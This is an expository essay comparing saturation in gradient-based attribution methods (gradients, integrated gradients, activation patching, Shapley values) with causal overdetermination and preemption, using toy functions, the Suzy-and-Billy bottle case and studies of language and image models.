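# Saturation in gradient-based attribution and its likeness to causal overdetermination

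## What are saturation and overdetermination, and why compare them?

Gradient-based attribution methods explain what a neural network did with one particular input. They give each part of the input, or each component inside the network, a number that represents its share in the output. The number comes from the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if that part changed very slightly. These methods are attractive because they take little computation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) explain in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that changing the parts one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each change, while a single backward pass produces scores for all of them.

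Saturation occurs when an output rises with an input up to some level and then stops rising. Where the output is flat, its slope with respect to the input is zero, so gradient-based attribution may give the input no credit even if that input alone raised the output to that level.

Philosophers and lawyers have long faced a puzzle that looks much the same. In overdetermination, two or more causes are present, and each would have been enough to produce the effect on its own. If one is removed, the effect remains, so it can seem that none of them mattered.

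### Two stones and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a glass bottle. The stones hit it at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Either stone alone would have broken it. Did Suzy's throw cause the bottle to break?

The usual test of causation is the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, traces most recent definitions of causation back to this idea, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. The test works with one thrower but fails with two, because without Suzy's throw Billy's stone would have broken the bottle, and vice versa. Neither throw passes the test, even though the bottle would still be standing if nobody had thrown. Each throw is a redundant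 cause, meaning that the effect still occurs if only that cause is removed, because another cause suffices.

One could accept the result and hold that the two throws together caused the breakage, though neither did individually. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, calls this view collectivism and argues against it. Someone who knew about only one of the throws could use it to predict and explain the breakage, and a judge would be unlikely to accept either vandal's plea that he didn't do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation rests on what would have happened otherwise, thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases, which therefore make poor tests of a theory. The disagreement matters little for reading attribution scores, because on either view it is a mistake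 to conclude from a zero beside each throw that the throwing had nothing to do with the breakage.

Overdetermination does not require a coincidence such as two stones striking at the same instant. Schaffer borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie in which a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, though a somewhat lighter blow would have done so too. One can divide the blow into parts that would each have been enough. Saturation in a network is often more like the hammer blow than the two stones, because the inputs add up to more than the output requires.

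In preemption, by contrast, one cause produces the effect and so stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. For example, Suzy's stone breaks the bottle first, and Billy's then passes through the space where the bottle stood. The but-for test fails for Suzy's throw here too, even though hers is the only throw that broke the bottle.

### A network as a causal model

Applying the but-for test to a network requires a precise sense of "without", which causal models provide. In Halpern's account, a causal model is a list of variables, with equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. An intervention sets a variable by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Solving the equations again then gives what would have happened.

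A trained network already has this form. Its variables are the inputs, the output and the activations in between (the numbers that neurons and other components compute and pass on), and its equations are its own arithmetic. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat networks as deterministic causal models of this kind. They also point out that an experimenter can measure and set every variable in a network with perfect precision, unlike in brains, economies or the weather. We can therefore find out what a network would have computed with one neuron set differently by running it again, whereas we can only argue about what the bottle would have done without Suzy.

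Because a number cannot be absent and can only have some other value, the researcher picks a reference input, also called a baseline, to compare the prediction against. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a default or neutral input that depends on the problem. For images of handwritten digits they use all zeros, which is the background of the image. For DNA sequences, one of their choices is the background frequency of each of the four letters. Running the network on the reference input also gives every internal component a reference value.

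Two quantities follow. The single effect of a component is the change in the output when one sets that component alone to its reference value, so it is the but-for test with a number attached. The joint effect is the change when one sets several components to their reference values together. For a function f with two inputs, where r1 is the reference value of x1 and a fall in the output counts as positive:

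single effect of x1 = f(x1, x2) − f(r1, x2)

Computing this takes a second run of the network. The gradient offers a guess at the answer without one:

gradient estimate = (x1 − r1) × (slope of f with respect to x1)

When r1 = 0, the estimate becomes "gradient times input", a common attribution score. Shrikumar and colleagues note that this score implicitly uses an all-zeros reference. The estimate extends the slope at the present input in a straight line back to the reference. For a linear function such as x1 + x2, the estimate is exact and the single effects add up to the joint effect, so both problems arise only when the function is nonlinear.

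### Activation patching

The same idea works on components deep inside a language model. Activation patching replaces one internal activation by its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model should continue with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris". The procedure goes as follows:

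1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one layer, with the saved Louvre value.
3. Compare the scores that the model now gives to "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the unpatched run.
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the patch moves the output towards "Paris", the overwritten activation had something to do with the landmark. The activation may also encode that the sentence is in English and states a fact, and setting it to zero would destroy all of that information. Patching roughly preserves those other features because the two prompts share them, so it isolates the landmark.

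Researchers call one prompt clean, usually the one with the behaviour they want to explain, and the other corrupted. Noising replaces a component's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupted run, and shows whether the component was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts the clean value into the corrupted run, and shows whether the component was sufficient to restore the behaviour. If the Colosseum prompt is the clean one, the four steps above are noising, and they measure a single effect, whose reference value comes from the Louvre run.

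Noising and denoising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that is active when A or B is active. Noising only A or only B does nothing, because the other is still clean, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. If C needs both A and B, the pattern reverses and noising is the better tool.

Patching each component of a large model separately takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching takes less because it uses gradients to compute a linear estimate of activation patching's effects for all components at once. This reliance on gradients means that flat slopes are also a problem for components inside the network.

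### The two-input example

A function with two inputs is enough to show the likeness between the stones and the slope:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

The output is the sum of the two inputs, x1 and x2, capped at 1. The actual input is (1, 1) and the reference input is (0, 0). A network with a single hidden unit can compute this as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network of this kind to introduce saturation.

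At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well past the cut-off, so f = 1. A small change to either input leaves the sum above 1 and the output where it was. Both gradients are therefore 0, and gradient times input is 1 × 0 = 0 for each. Inside the network, the hidden unit receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which lies on the flat side of the ReLU, so no slope gets through to the inputs. Removing an input here means setting it to 0, with these results:

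| Intervention | x1 + x2 | f | Fall in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | – |
| Remove x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both single effects are 0 and the joint effect is 1. The bottle example has the same structure, with x1 as Suzy's throw and x2 as Billy's. If we remove the inputs one at a time, in either order, the output stays at 1 after the first removal and drops to 0 after the second. Denoising, by contrast, starts from (0, 0), and restoring either input alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

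### Two ways for a zero to mislead

In this example the gradient and the single effect are both zero, but they concern different changes to Suzy's throw. The gradient describes what happens if she throws slightly more softly, while the single effect describes what happens if she doesn't throw at all. Shrikumar and colleagues come close to treating the two zeros as one fact. They present the example as a failure to model saturation, and attribute this failure both to methods that use gradients and to methods that change one input at a time.

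The difference appears when Suzy throws alone and twice as hard as she needs to, which in the same function is the input (2, 0). The sum is again 2 and the gradient again 0, since a slightly softer throw would also have broken the bottle. But removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the single effect is 1 and the gradient score of 0 is a wrong estimate of it. The single effect is itself accurate here, and the but-for test correctly identifies Suzy's throw as a cause.

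At (1, 1), by contrast, each single effect is exactly 0, and the gradient correctly estimates it as 0. The single effect fails here as a test of causation, and measuring it more precisely cannot help because the estimate has no error. The problem doesn't depend on a flat slope either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example without slopes, in which two internal nodes A and B each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is "A or B". When the input is 1, switching off either node alone leaves the output at 1. A circuit with only A, a circuit with only B and the full circuit reproduce the original behaviour equally well.

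*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) places the gap in the framework itself, since a causal model gives the effects of interventions but does not determine what counts as a cause in a particular instance. That also requires a definition of actual cause, such as Halpern and Pearl's.

Researchers who patch language models have reason to worry about this. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives a causal version of the two-input example, in which two neurons each suffice to drive a third nearly to the upper plateau of its response. When both are active, intervening on either one barely changes the third's response, so a search that tests one component at a time would miss both. Mueller regards redundancy as very common in networks, partly because people can prune or compress them without much loss. He also concedes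 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though cases of preemption had been documented. When several components push towards the same output, he expects their effects usually to add up, which leaves each with a measurable share. The case for concern in 2024 therefore rested on general redundancy and small constructed examples, and exact zeros like those in the two-input example may be rarer in practice than small, misleading numbers.

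The remedies address different failures. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from the reference input to the actual one, and DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, uses the whole difference from the reference instead of the slope. Both can give credit to x1 and x2 at (1, 1), where removing either input alone changes nothing. Corrections to attribution patching aim to match the true result of patching one component. Matching it would fix the score for Suzy throwing alone, but at (1, 1) the true result is zero, so even an exact correction would give neither input any credit.

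## Does a zero gradient mean that a cause is redundant?

The gradient and the but-for test are closely related. Suppose we lower x1 by some amount h, leave x2 where it is, and divide the fall in the output by h:

fall per unit removed = [f(x1, x2) − f(x1 − h, x2)] / h

If we lower x1 by an amount h that takes it all the way back to its reference value, the fall in the output is the single effect. As h shrinks, the ratio of the fall to h approaches the gradient, so the gradient is the limit of the single-removal test for ever smaller removals.

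Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the relation exact. They use a reference of zero, but the same holds for any reference value r1:

single effect of x1 = (x1 − r1) × (average slope as x1 goes from r1 to its present value, with x2 fixed)

The gradient estimate replaces this average with the slope at the present input. This is like calculating the distance of a drive from its duration and the speedometer reading on arrival. The result is correct if the speed was constant, but it is zero if the car has already stopped.

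The gradient and the single effect both hold x2 at its present value, so neither detects the redundancy in the two-input example. With x2 = 1, the output is already at its cap and stays flat while x1 goes from 0 to 1. The gradient also ignores the slope everywhere except at the present input, though the error this adds can be small. In a simple classifier of handwritten digits that Ancona and colleagues tested, gradient times input came closer to the single effects than the other gradient-based methods did, which suggests that the slopes hardly changed as each pixel went to zero.

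### Five small cases

In the table below, the reference value is always 0. The joint effect is how much the output falls when all the variables in the row are set to 0.

| Function | Present values | Gradient | Single effect | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | (1, 1) | x1: 0, x2: 0 | x1: 0, x2: 0 | 1 |
| min(1, x) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| max(x1, x2) | (1, 0.9) | x1: 1, x2: 0 | x1: 0.1, x2: 0 | 1 |
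| min(x1, x2) | (2, 1) | x1: 0, x2: 1 | x1: 1, x2: 1 | 1 |
| x + m, where m = −x | x = 1, m = −1 | x: 0, m: 1 | x: 0, m: −1 | 0 |

The top row is the two-input example, where the gradient is zero and the cause really is redundant.

In the second row, Suzy throws alone, twice as hard as she needs to. The slope is 1 while x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 from there to 2, so the average slope is ½, and 2 × ½ gives the correct single effect of 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function to show that gradients violate a requirement called sensitivity. Under this requirement, if an input differs from the reference in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must receive a non-zero score. The requirement doesn't cover redundancy. The single effect satisfies it, because when only one feature differs, the single effect is the whole difference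 in output, but it still gives x1 and x2 scores of zero in the top row.

A redundant cause can also have a large gradient. The output of max(x1, x2) equals the larger input. At (1, 0.9) that is x1, so its gradient is 1, and the gradient estimate implies that setting x1 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In fact the output would fall only to 0.9, the value of x2. An ordinary ReLU network can compute this function because max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out. Whether x1 is redundant depends on which effect we want to explain. If the effect is an output above 0.5, x1 is redundant because either input is enough, but if the effect is an output of exactly 1, x1 is necessary.

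A cause can be necessary even when its gradient is zero. The function min(x1, x2) outputs the smaller of its inputs. At (2, 1), reducing x1 slightly doesn't change the output, so the gradient with respect to x1 is 0. But removing either input by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both are necessary and neither is redundant.

**Cancellation.** In the last row, the network computes m from x. When x rises a little, m falls by the same amount, so the output stays at 0 and the gradient with respect to x is 1 − 1 = 0. The output is a flat line when plotted against x alone, but no unit has reached a plateau, and every link in the calculation has a slope of 1 or −1. The variable x is also not a redundant cause of anything, since the output is 0 with or without both variables. Setting x to 0 while holding m at −1 would lower the output by 1, but normally m would rise to 0 and the output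 would not change.

Mueller discusses a parallel example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have lived anyway. The variable m corresponds to the ducking. When the cancellation is exact, the zero gradient correctly reflects that x has no overall effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat nearly exact cancellation as a source of missed components unrelated to saturation, since a small error in estimating one path can hide the real effect that remains.

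### How common are flat gradients?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured saturation in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs, scaled each one's pixels up from zero to their actual brightness, and recorded the score for the winning class. The score levelled off for every image, and for most at about a fifth of that brightness. The same thing happened before the final softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, and in the layers further down.

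The gradients were also misleading. For a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blanking out those areas left the classification unchanged and raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. The same work offers the hypothesis that an accurate network is so flat because gradients for important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well, when its inputs lie far from the boundary between classes.

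This is good evidence that a flat slope often accompanies a large joint effect. But it provides little evidence about redundancy, because all the pixels changed together. A few pixels that were each indispensable could produce the same curve as thousands that could replace one another. Distinguishing these cases also requires removing pixels separately.

### The pattern that does indicate redundancy

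A zero gradient does not establish that a cause is redundant, since the gradient can also be zero for a sole cause, for a necessary cause present in more than the required amount, and for a cause whose effects cancel. A redundant cause can also have a nonzero gradient, as x1 does in the max example, where its gradient is 1. Whatever the gradient, a set of causes with small individual effects but a large joint effect indicates redundancy.

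For two components whose removal lowers the output, one can test for redundancy by comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. In the two-input example, the sum is 0 and the joint effect is 1. For max, they are 0.1 and 1. For min, the sum is 2 and the joint effect is only 1, because removing either input already lowers the output to 0. The comparison with the sum is needed because a large joint effect and one small single effect are not enough to show redundancy. If a network computes x1 and ignores x2, then at (1, 1) the single effects are 1 and 0 and the joint effect is 1, but x2 is irrelevant and neither input is redundant.

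The word "redundancy" does not always refer to this pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) removed internal features of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, singly and in groups. The combined effects were smaller than the separate effects would suggest, with a ratio of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three, which the paper interprets as a sign of redundancy. The features may carry overlapping information. But when removing two components together does less damage than the sum of removing each, the case resembles min, where removing either input lowers the output, more than it resembles two stones breaking one bottle.

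Comparing single and joint effects can fail to reveal redundancy. If three inputs would each be enough, removing any two leaves the output unchanged, so a search over pairs finds nothing. In a larger group, cooperation between some inputs can offset redundancy between others. Take a network that computes (A or B) + (C and D), with all four variables at 1. The single effects of A and B are 0, those of C and D are 1, and the joint effect of removing all four is 2. The sum of the single effects equals the joint effect even though A and B are redundant. The comparison also can't distinguish preemption from two sufficient causes acting at once, because a perfect backup that starts working only after the main cause is removed produces the same numbers.

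Whether inputs are redundant causes also depends on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution scores have meaning only relative to a reference and the other choices behind them. In the two-input example, a reference of (0.5, 0.5) already gives an output of 1. Both single effects and the joint effect are then 0, so there is no difference in output for x1 and x2 to be redundant causes of. The slope at (1, 1) is 0 under either reference, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

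No list with one score per input can contain all of this information. In the two-input example, scores that match the single effects are both 0, so they can't add up to the joint effect of 1. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the methods they study, the scores match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the network behaves linearly. They also compared two ways of ranking the pixels in an image of a handwritten zero. Deleting pixels in order of their single effects lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it further. They think this may be because many pixels in the centre of the image had little effect alone but a considerable effect together.

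### Mueller's case against testing one component at a time

Mueller thinks interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes, because most of its causal methods change one component at a time. Besides the evidence from pruning, he points out that many neurons in a single layer act at once, and some of them probably have similar effects.

To put numbers on his example of two neurons near a plateau, suppose neurons A1 and A2 drive a neuron B, and each equals 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Let B be the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, of 8 × A1 + 8 × A2 − 4.

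| Active neurons | Activation of B |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.018 |
| One | 0.982 |
| Both | 0.999994 |

With both neurons active, the joint effect is 0.98 and each single effect is 0.018. The gradient estimate for each neuron is about 0.00005. Both failures occur here. The gradient understates the single effect by a factor of several hundred, and even the exact single effect is less than a fiftieth of the joint effect.

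The two neurons can respond to different things. Mueller imagines that A1 responds to geographical terms, A2 responds to political terms, and B promotes the names of countries. A1 and A2 could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but more varied questions would show how they differ.

Mueller regards preemption as easier to investigate than simultaneous causes, because a researcher can remove a known component and see which others now matter. He says simple ablation would find the main cause and miss only the backup. That holds only if the backup is imperfect, because a backup that fully restored the output would hide the main cause as well. With simultaneous causes there is no obvious place to start, and trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.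 Among other remedies, he recommends switching components on as well as off.

### Two objections

A researcher with many components to search might accept missing a few, but Mueller replies that the misses may not be random. If a network stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, testing components one at a time will keep missing the more redundant kinds and give a biased picture of the network.

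The reply is sound but limited, because it rests on a possibility and Mueller doesn't say which kinds of information are at risk. The force of the objection also depends on how much a method misses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a given task. A greedy search tests connections in turn and permanently removes each one that seems useless. If two connections are redundant, it removes one, which makes the other essential, so it keeps the other. The circuit then lacks a spare but still includes the function. Gradient-based noising scores every connection from the intact network, where both look useless, so by their analysis it misses the pair. Missing the pair is bad both for someone who only wants to know how the network can do the task and for someone who plans to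 switch the behaviour off by removing what they found. Missing only the spare may be acceptable to the first person, but it is a serious loss for the second.

**Networks are continuous.** In the stone-throwing cases, something either is a cause or is not, while a network's components have effects of every size. One could therefore object that a partial cause should receive a partial score. Lewis's later account of causation as influence on how an effect occurs supports this view. Mueller answers that groups of components that push B to similar values remain hard to recover by changing one member at a time. He adds that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, which turns continuous scores back into a list of causes and non-causes.

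The logistic example supports Mueller. It is true that neither neuron has a single effect of exactly zero, as the objection holds. But a third neuron that added only 0.02 to the same activation would rank above both, although A1 and A2 together account for 0.98. A threshold low enough to include the pair would also include everything else with a similarly small effect. The objection is much stronger where effects add up, because each component's score then reflects its share. How much Mueller's argument matters therefore depends on how often real networks combine causes in each way.

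### Has anyone found it in language models?

When Mueller wrote in 2024, the documented cases were of preemption, with some attention heads taking over when others fail. Nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, that is, a group of components that has the same effect on the output whether some or all of them are active.

Chen and colleagues partly fill the gap. They studied GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and classed a connection as part of an "OR gate" if denoising identified it and noising did not. Removing one such connection had little effect on the output. That result partly follows from the classification, because noising does not identify connections whose removal has little effect.

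Removing whole circuits gave a stronger result. On this and two other tasks, removing a circuit found with both kinds of patching hurt performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, and the gap was widest for the gradient-based method. Noising alone had apparently missed connections that mattered together. The connections in an OR gate nearly always came from components with the same function, so some may be backups of the kind already known. The study also gives some support to Mueller's expectation that effects usually add up, since connections whose effects add up contributed far more to the output than OR or AND gates did.

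Later research on attention layers has produced more direct evidence of redundancy. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that, in models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, by the end of training removing single attention heads no longer revealed the circuit for copying text. The paper attributes this to circuits spreading into redundant copies, but the same result could also occur if many heads each contributed a small, additive share.

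By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a backup and found almost none. The study located the connections that four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, use to process whether something is alive. It then removed them and ran the same gradient-based search on what was left. The original circuits had reproduced at least 85% of the models' behaviour by the study's measure, while the best replacements reproduced less than 0.05%. The method is a fair test for a single backup, which would become essential once the main circuit was removed. It could miss two backups that were each sufficient, since neither would then stand out in the search, and it cannot rule out redundant causes inside the removed circuit.

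## How do integrated gradients divide credit between redundant inputs?

The single effect of x1 is the distance from its reference value to its present value, multiplied by the average slope along the way while x2 stays fixed. Integrated gradients use the same calculation, except that x2 moves as well. Every input starts at its reference value and travels to its present value at a steady rate, so that all of them are halfway at the same time. For a photograph with a black reference, the path is a series of copies of the picture that brighten from black to full strength. Sundararajan and colleagues, who set out the method in full in 2017, define the score of input i as:

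IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα

Here x is the actual input, r is the reference input, and α is the fraction of the path from r to x covered so far. The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to input i along that path. If the slope is constant, the score equals the gradient estimate.

### Why the scores add up

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the actual input and the reference input.

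1. Write g(α) for the output at the point a fraction α along the path, so g(0) = f(r) and g(1) = f(x).
2. As α grows, each input changes at the rate xᵢ − rᵢ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.
3. Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(r).

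An isolated point on the path where the gradient is undefined, such as where a ReLU switches off, does not affect the attributions, because a single point adds nothing to an integral.

Completeness implies the sensitivity requirement that plain gradients violate, because if only one input differs from the reference, that input must receive the whole difference in output. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued for completeness in 2016 because scores based on removing features can be too small when the features are alternatives and too large when they are jointly required.

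The other main requirement is implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input should receive the same scores, whatever their internal wiring. Otherwise, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* points out, the scores may carry information about the architecture. Integrated gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function's slopes. As a result, if one network uses two inputs at once and another uses one input as a backup for the other, the input scores will be the same for both networks as long as they compute the same function.

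When redundant inputs are perfectly matched, the credit that integrated gradients assign can depend on how the network computes the function. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), the path from (0, 0) runs along the line x1 = x2, where the function has a corner at every point and therefore no gradient. Software still returns scores, because it assigns ReLU a slope at zero. If that slope is zero, x2 gets all the credit when the network computes the function as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and x1 gets it all when the network computes ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. In both cases, the scores sum to the change in the function's value.

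### The two-input example on different paths

For f = min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), the straight path from (0, 0) passes through the points (a, a), where the inputs sum to 2a. The slope with respect to each input is 1 until the sum reaches the cap at a = 1/2, and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by each input's change of 1 gives each input a credit of 1/2. By the same division, Suzy and Billy would each get half the credit for the broken bottle.

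Other paths divide the credit differently. Suppose x1 increases to 1 while x2 stays at 0, and then x2 increases. The slope is 1 while x1 increases, so x1 receives a credit of 1. The output has reached its cap before x2 starts to increase, so x2 receives 0.

| Starting point | How the inputs move | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Both together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 0 |
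| (0, 0) | x2 first, then x1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | x1 only | 0 | – |

In the last row, x2 is already at 1 while x1 changes, so by the identity from Ancona and colleagues the integral equals the effect of changing x1 alone. This is zero even though the integral covers the full range of x1, so integration alone does not restore credit to a redundant cause. Credit is restored only if x2 is also low for part of the path, and here it is shared equally because the two inputs rise together.

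When Suzy throws alone and twice as hard as she needs to, at (2, 0), averaging the gradients along the path is enough to correct a bad estimate of her throw's single effect. Only x1 differs from the reference, so integrated gradients and the single effect follow the same path, and both give 1. When both inputs differ from the reference, they move together along the path, so integrated gradients measure a different quantity from the single effect.

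The scores also depend on how large the inputs are. At (2, 1), x1 changes twice as much as x2 along the path. The sum is 3a, which reaches the cap at a = 1/3, so the average slope is 1/3 for each input and the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. Yet either input alone would have been enough to bring the output to 1. Similarly, if Suzy throws nine times as hard as Billy, and Billy's throw is just strong enough to break the bottle, she gets 0.9 and he gets 0.1. This division is misleading for someone who wants to know whose throw could have broken the bottle, because either could have.

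Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path by symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the two have equal present values and equal reference values, their scores should be equal. They prove that among methods that follow one path, only the straight line guarantees this for every function. Economists already used the same integral in Aumann–Shapley cost sharing, which divides the cost of a project among its users. Sarpong and Commey caution that uniqueness results of this kind first restrict which methods are considered, so the method still depends on assumptions.

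### Equal scores from different structures

In many simple cases, symmetry and completeness together determine the scores, which limits what we can learn from the scores. For example, three different functions might each have two interchangeable inputs and an output that rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the present values (1, 1).

| Function | Single effects | Joint effect | Integrated gradients |
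|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| (x1 + x2) / 2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| x1 × x2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the top row either input is enough, in the middle row each adds half, and in the bottom row both are necessary. Integrated gradients give the same attributions in all three rows. They show that both inputs contributed, but only the single effects show that the inputs in the top row are redundant. Replacing single effects with integrated gradients therefore gives redundant causes a score but removes the evidence that they are redundant.

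The scores also shrink as the number of redundant inputs grows. Suppose n inputs all equal 1 and the output is their sum, capped at 1. The sum along the path is n × a, which reaches the cap at a = 1/n, so each input receives a score of 1/n. With 100 such inputs, each gets 0.01, although any one of them could have produced the whole output alone.

This dilution can distort a ranking. If another input y independently contributes 0.1, its score of 0.1 is ten times that of any of the hundred redundant inputs, even though together they account for an output of 1. Adding up the group's scores recovers the 1, but only if the researcher already knows which inputs belong together. In images, it is natural to guess that neighbouring pixels do, since they often show the same object. A method called XRAI divides the picture into segments and combines the scores within each. There is no such natural guess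 for redundant inputs that lie far apart or look unrelated.

### Comparison with the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To apply it to a network, one switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it, taken over all possible orders.

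In the two-input example, the Shapley value averages each input's contribution over two orders. The input that goes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 1/2, the same credit that integrated gradients assign. With n redundant inputs, each goes first in 1/n of the orders and receives 1/n, so the Shapley value dilutes credit in the same way as integrated gradients.

The two methods agree whenever symmetry and completeness determine the answer. They also agree for any sum of terms in which each input appears at most to the first power, such as x1 + x2 − x1 × x2. This is because both methods divide credit for a product of k inputs equally among them, if the inputs are measured from their reference values, and both score a sum by adding the scores of its terms. Sarpong and Commey work through the simplest case, x1 × x2 with a zero reference, where both methods give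 each input 1/2. The methods still agree if we add terms that each depend on a single input, however curved those terms are. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

In other cases, the two methods can give different results. For the two-input example at (2, 1), the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while integrated gradients give 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley value uses only the outputs with each input fully on or fully off. Either input alone is enough to produce the full output, so the first input's larger value doesn't increase its share.

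Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero reference. All along the straight path x1 is the smaller input, so integrated gradients give it all the credit, while the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. They regard the preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. For min, one could defend giving everything to x1, since the output would rise only if x1 rose. But the same behaviour causes trouble with redundant causes. Consider this function at (1, 1), again with a zero reference:

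f(x1, x2) = min(1, 2 × x1 + ReLU(2 × x2 − 1))

Either input alone produces the full output of 1. But on the straight path, x1 brings the output to its cap at a = 1/2, just where x2 would begin to contribute. Integrated gradients therefore give x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, missing a redundant cause, while the Shapley values are 1/2 for each input. The order in which the inputs act comes from scaling them up together, not from the network, and a network's response to a half-strength input may have little to do with how it processed the real one.

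The Shapley value is the safer choice for redundant causes because it includes orders in which each input goes first, but it needs much more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even one order requires 10,000 runs of the network. They estimate that integrated gradients need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. They also worry that the Shapley value's mixtures of original and reference pixels look unlike anything in the training data. The dimmed photographs along the straight path of integrated gradients are less strange than these mixtures, but they can also be unlike the training data.

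### Flat stretches in image classifiers

In the small examples, the flat part of the path contributes nothing to any score. Measurements of the Inception image classifier by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2016 suggested something similar. Pixel gradients were much larger in dim copies of a photograph and nearly zero, on average, in brighter ones. In a picture of a camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay on the camera when the image was dim, and moved to the region above it as the image brightened. Adding up gradients along the path therefore gave weight to the stretch where the classifier's score was rising.

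They tested the result by blanking out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels, a tenth of each image, 100 at a time. Across 150 images, blanking the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered the score more than blanking those with the largest ordinary gradients. Because this test removes pixels in groups, it can detect redundant ones. But they acknowledged that the score may fall simply because a partly blanked image is unlike anything the network saw in training.

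Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, examined how much the flat stretch contributes. They split the path at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise, and calculated integrated gradients separately for the parts before and after. By completeness, the scores from the later part sum to only 10% of the change in output. But the total size of the later scores, ignoring their signs, was 2.5 times that of the earlier ones for Inception-v3, and 1.8 times for ResNet-50 and VGG-19, averaged over 2,500 images. Even with the split at 99% of the rise, the later total was 1.6 times as large for Inception-v3.

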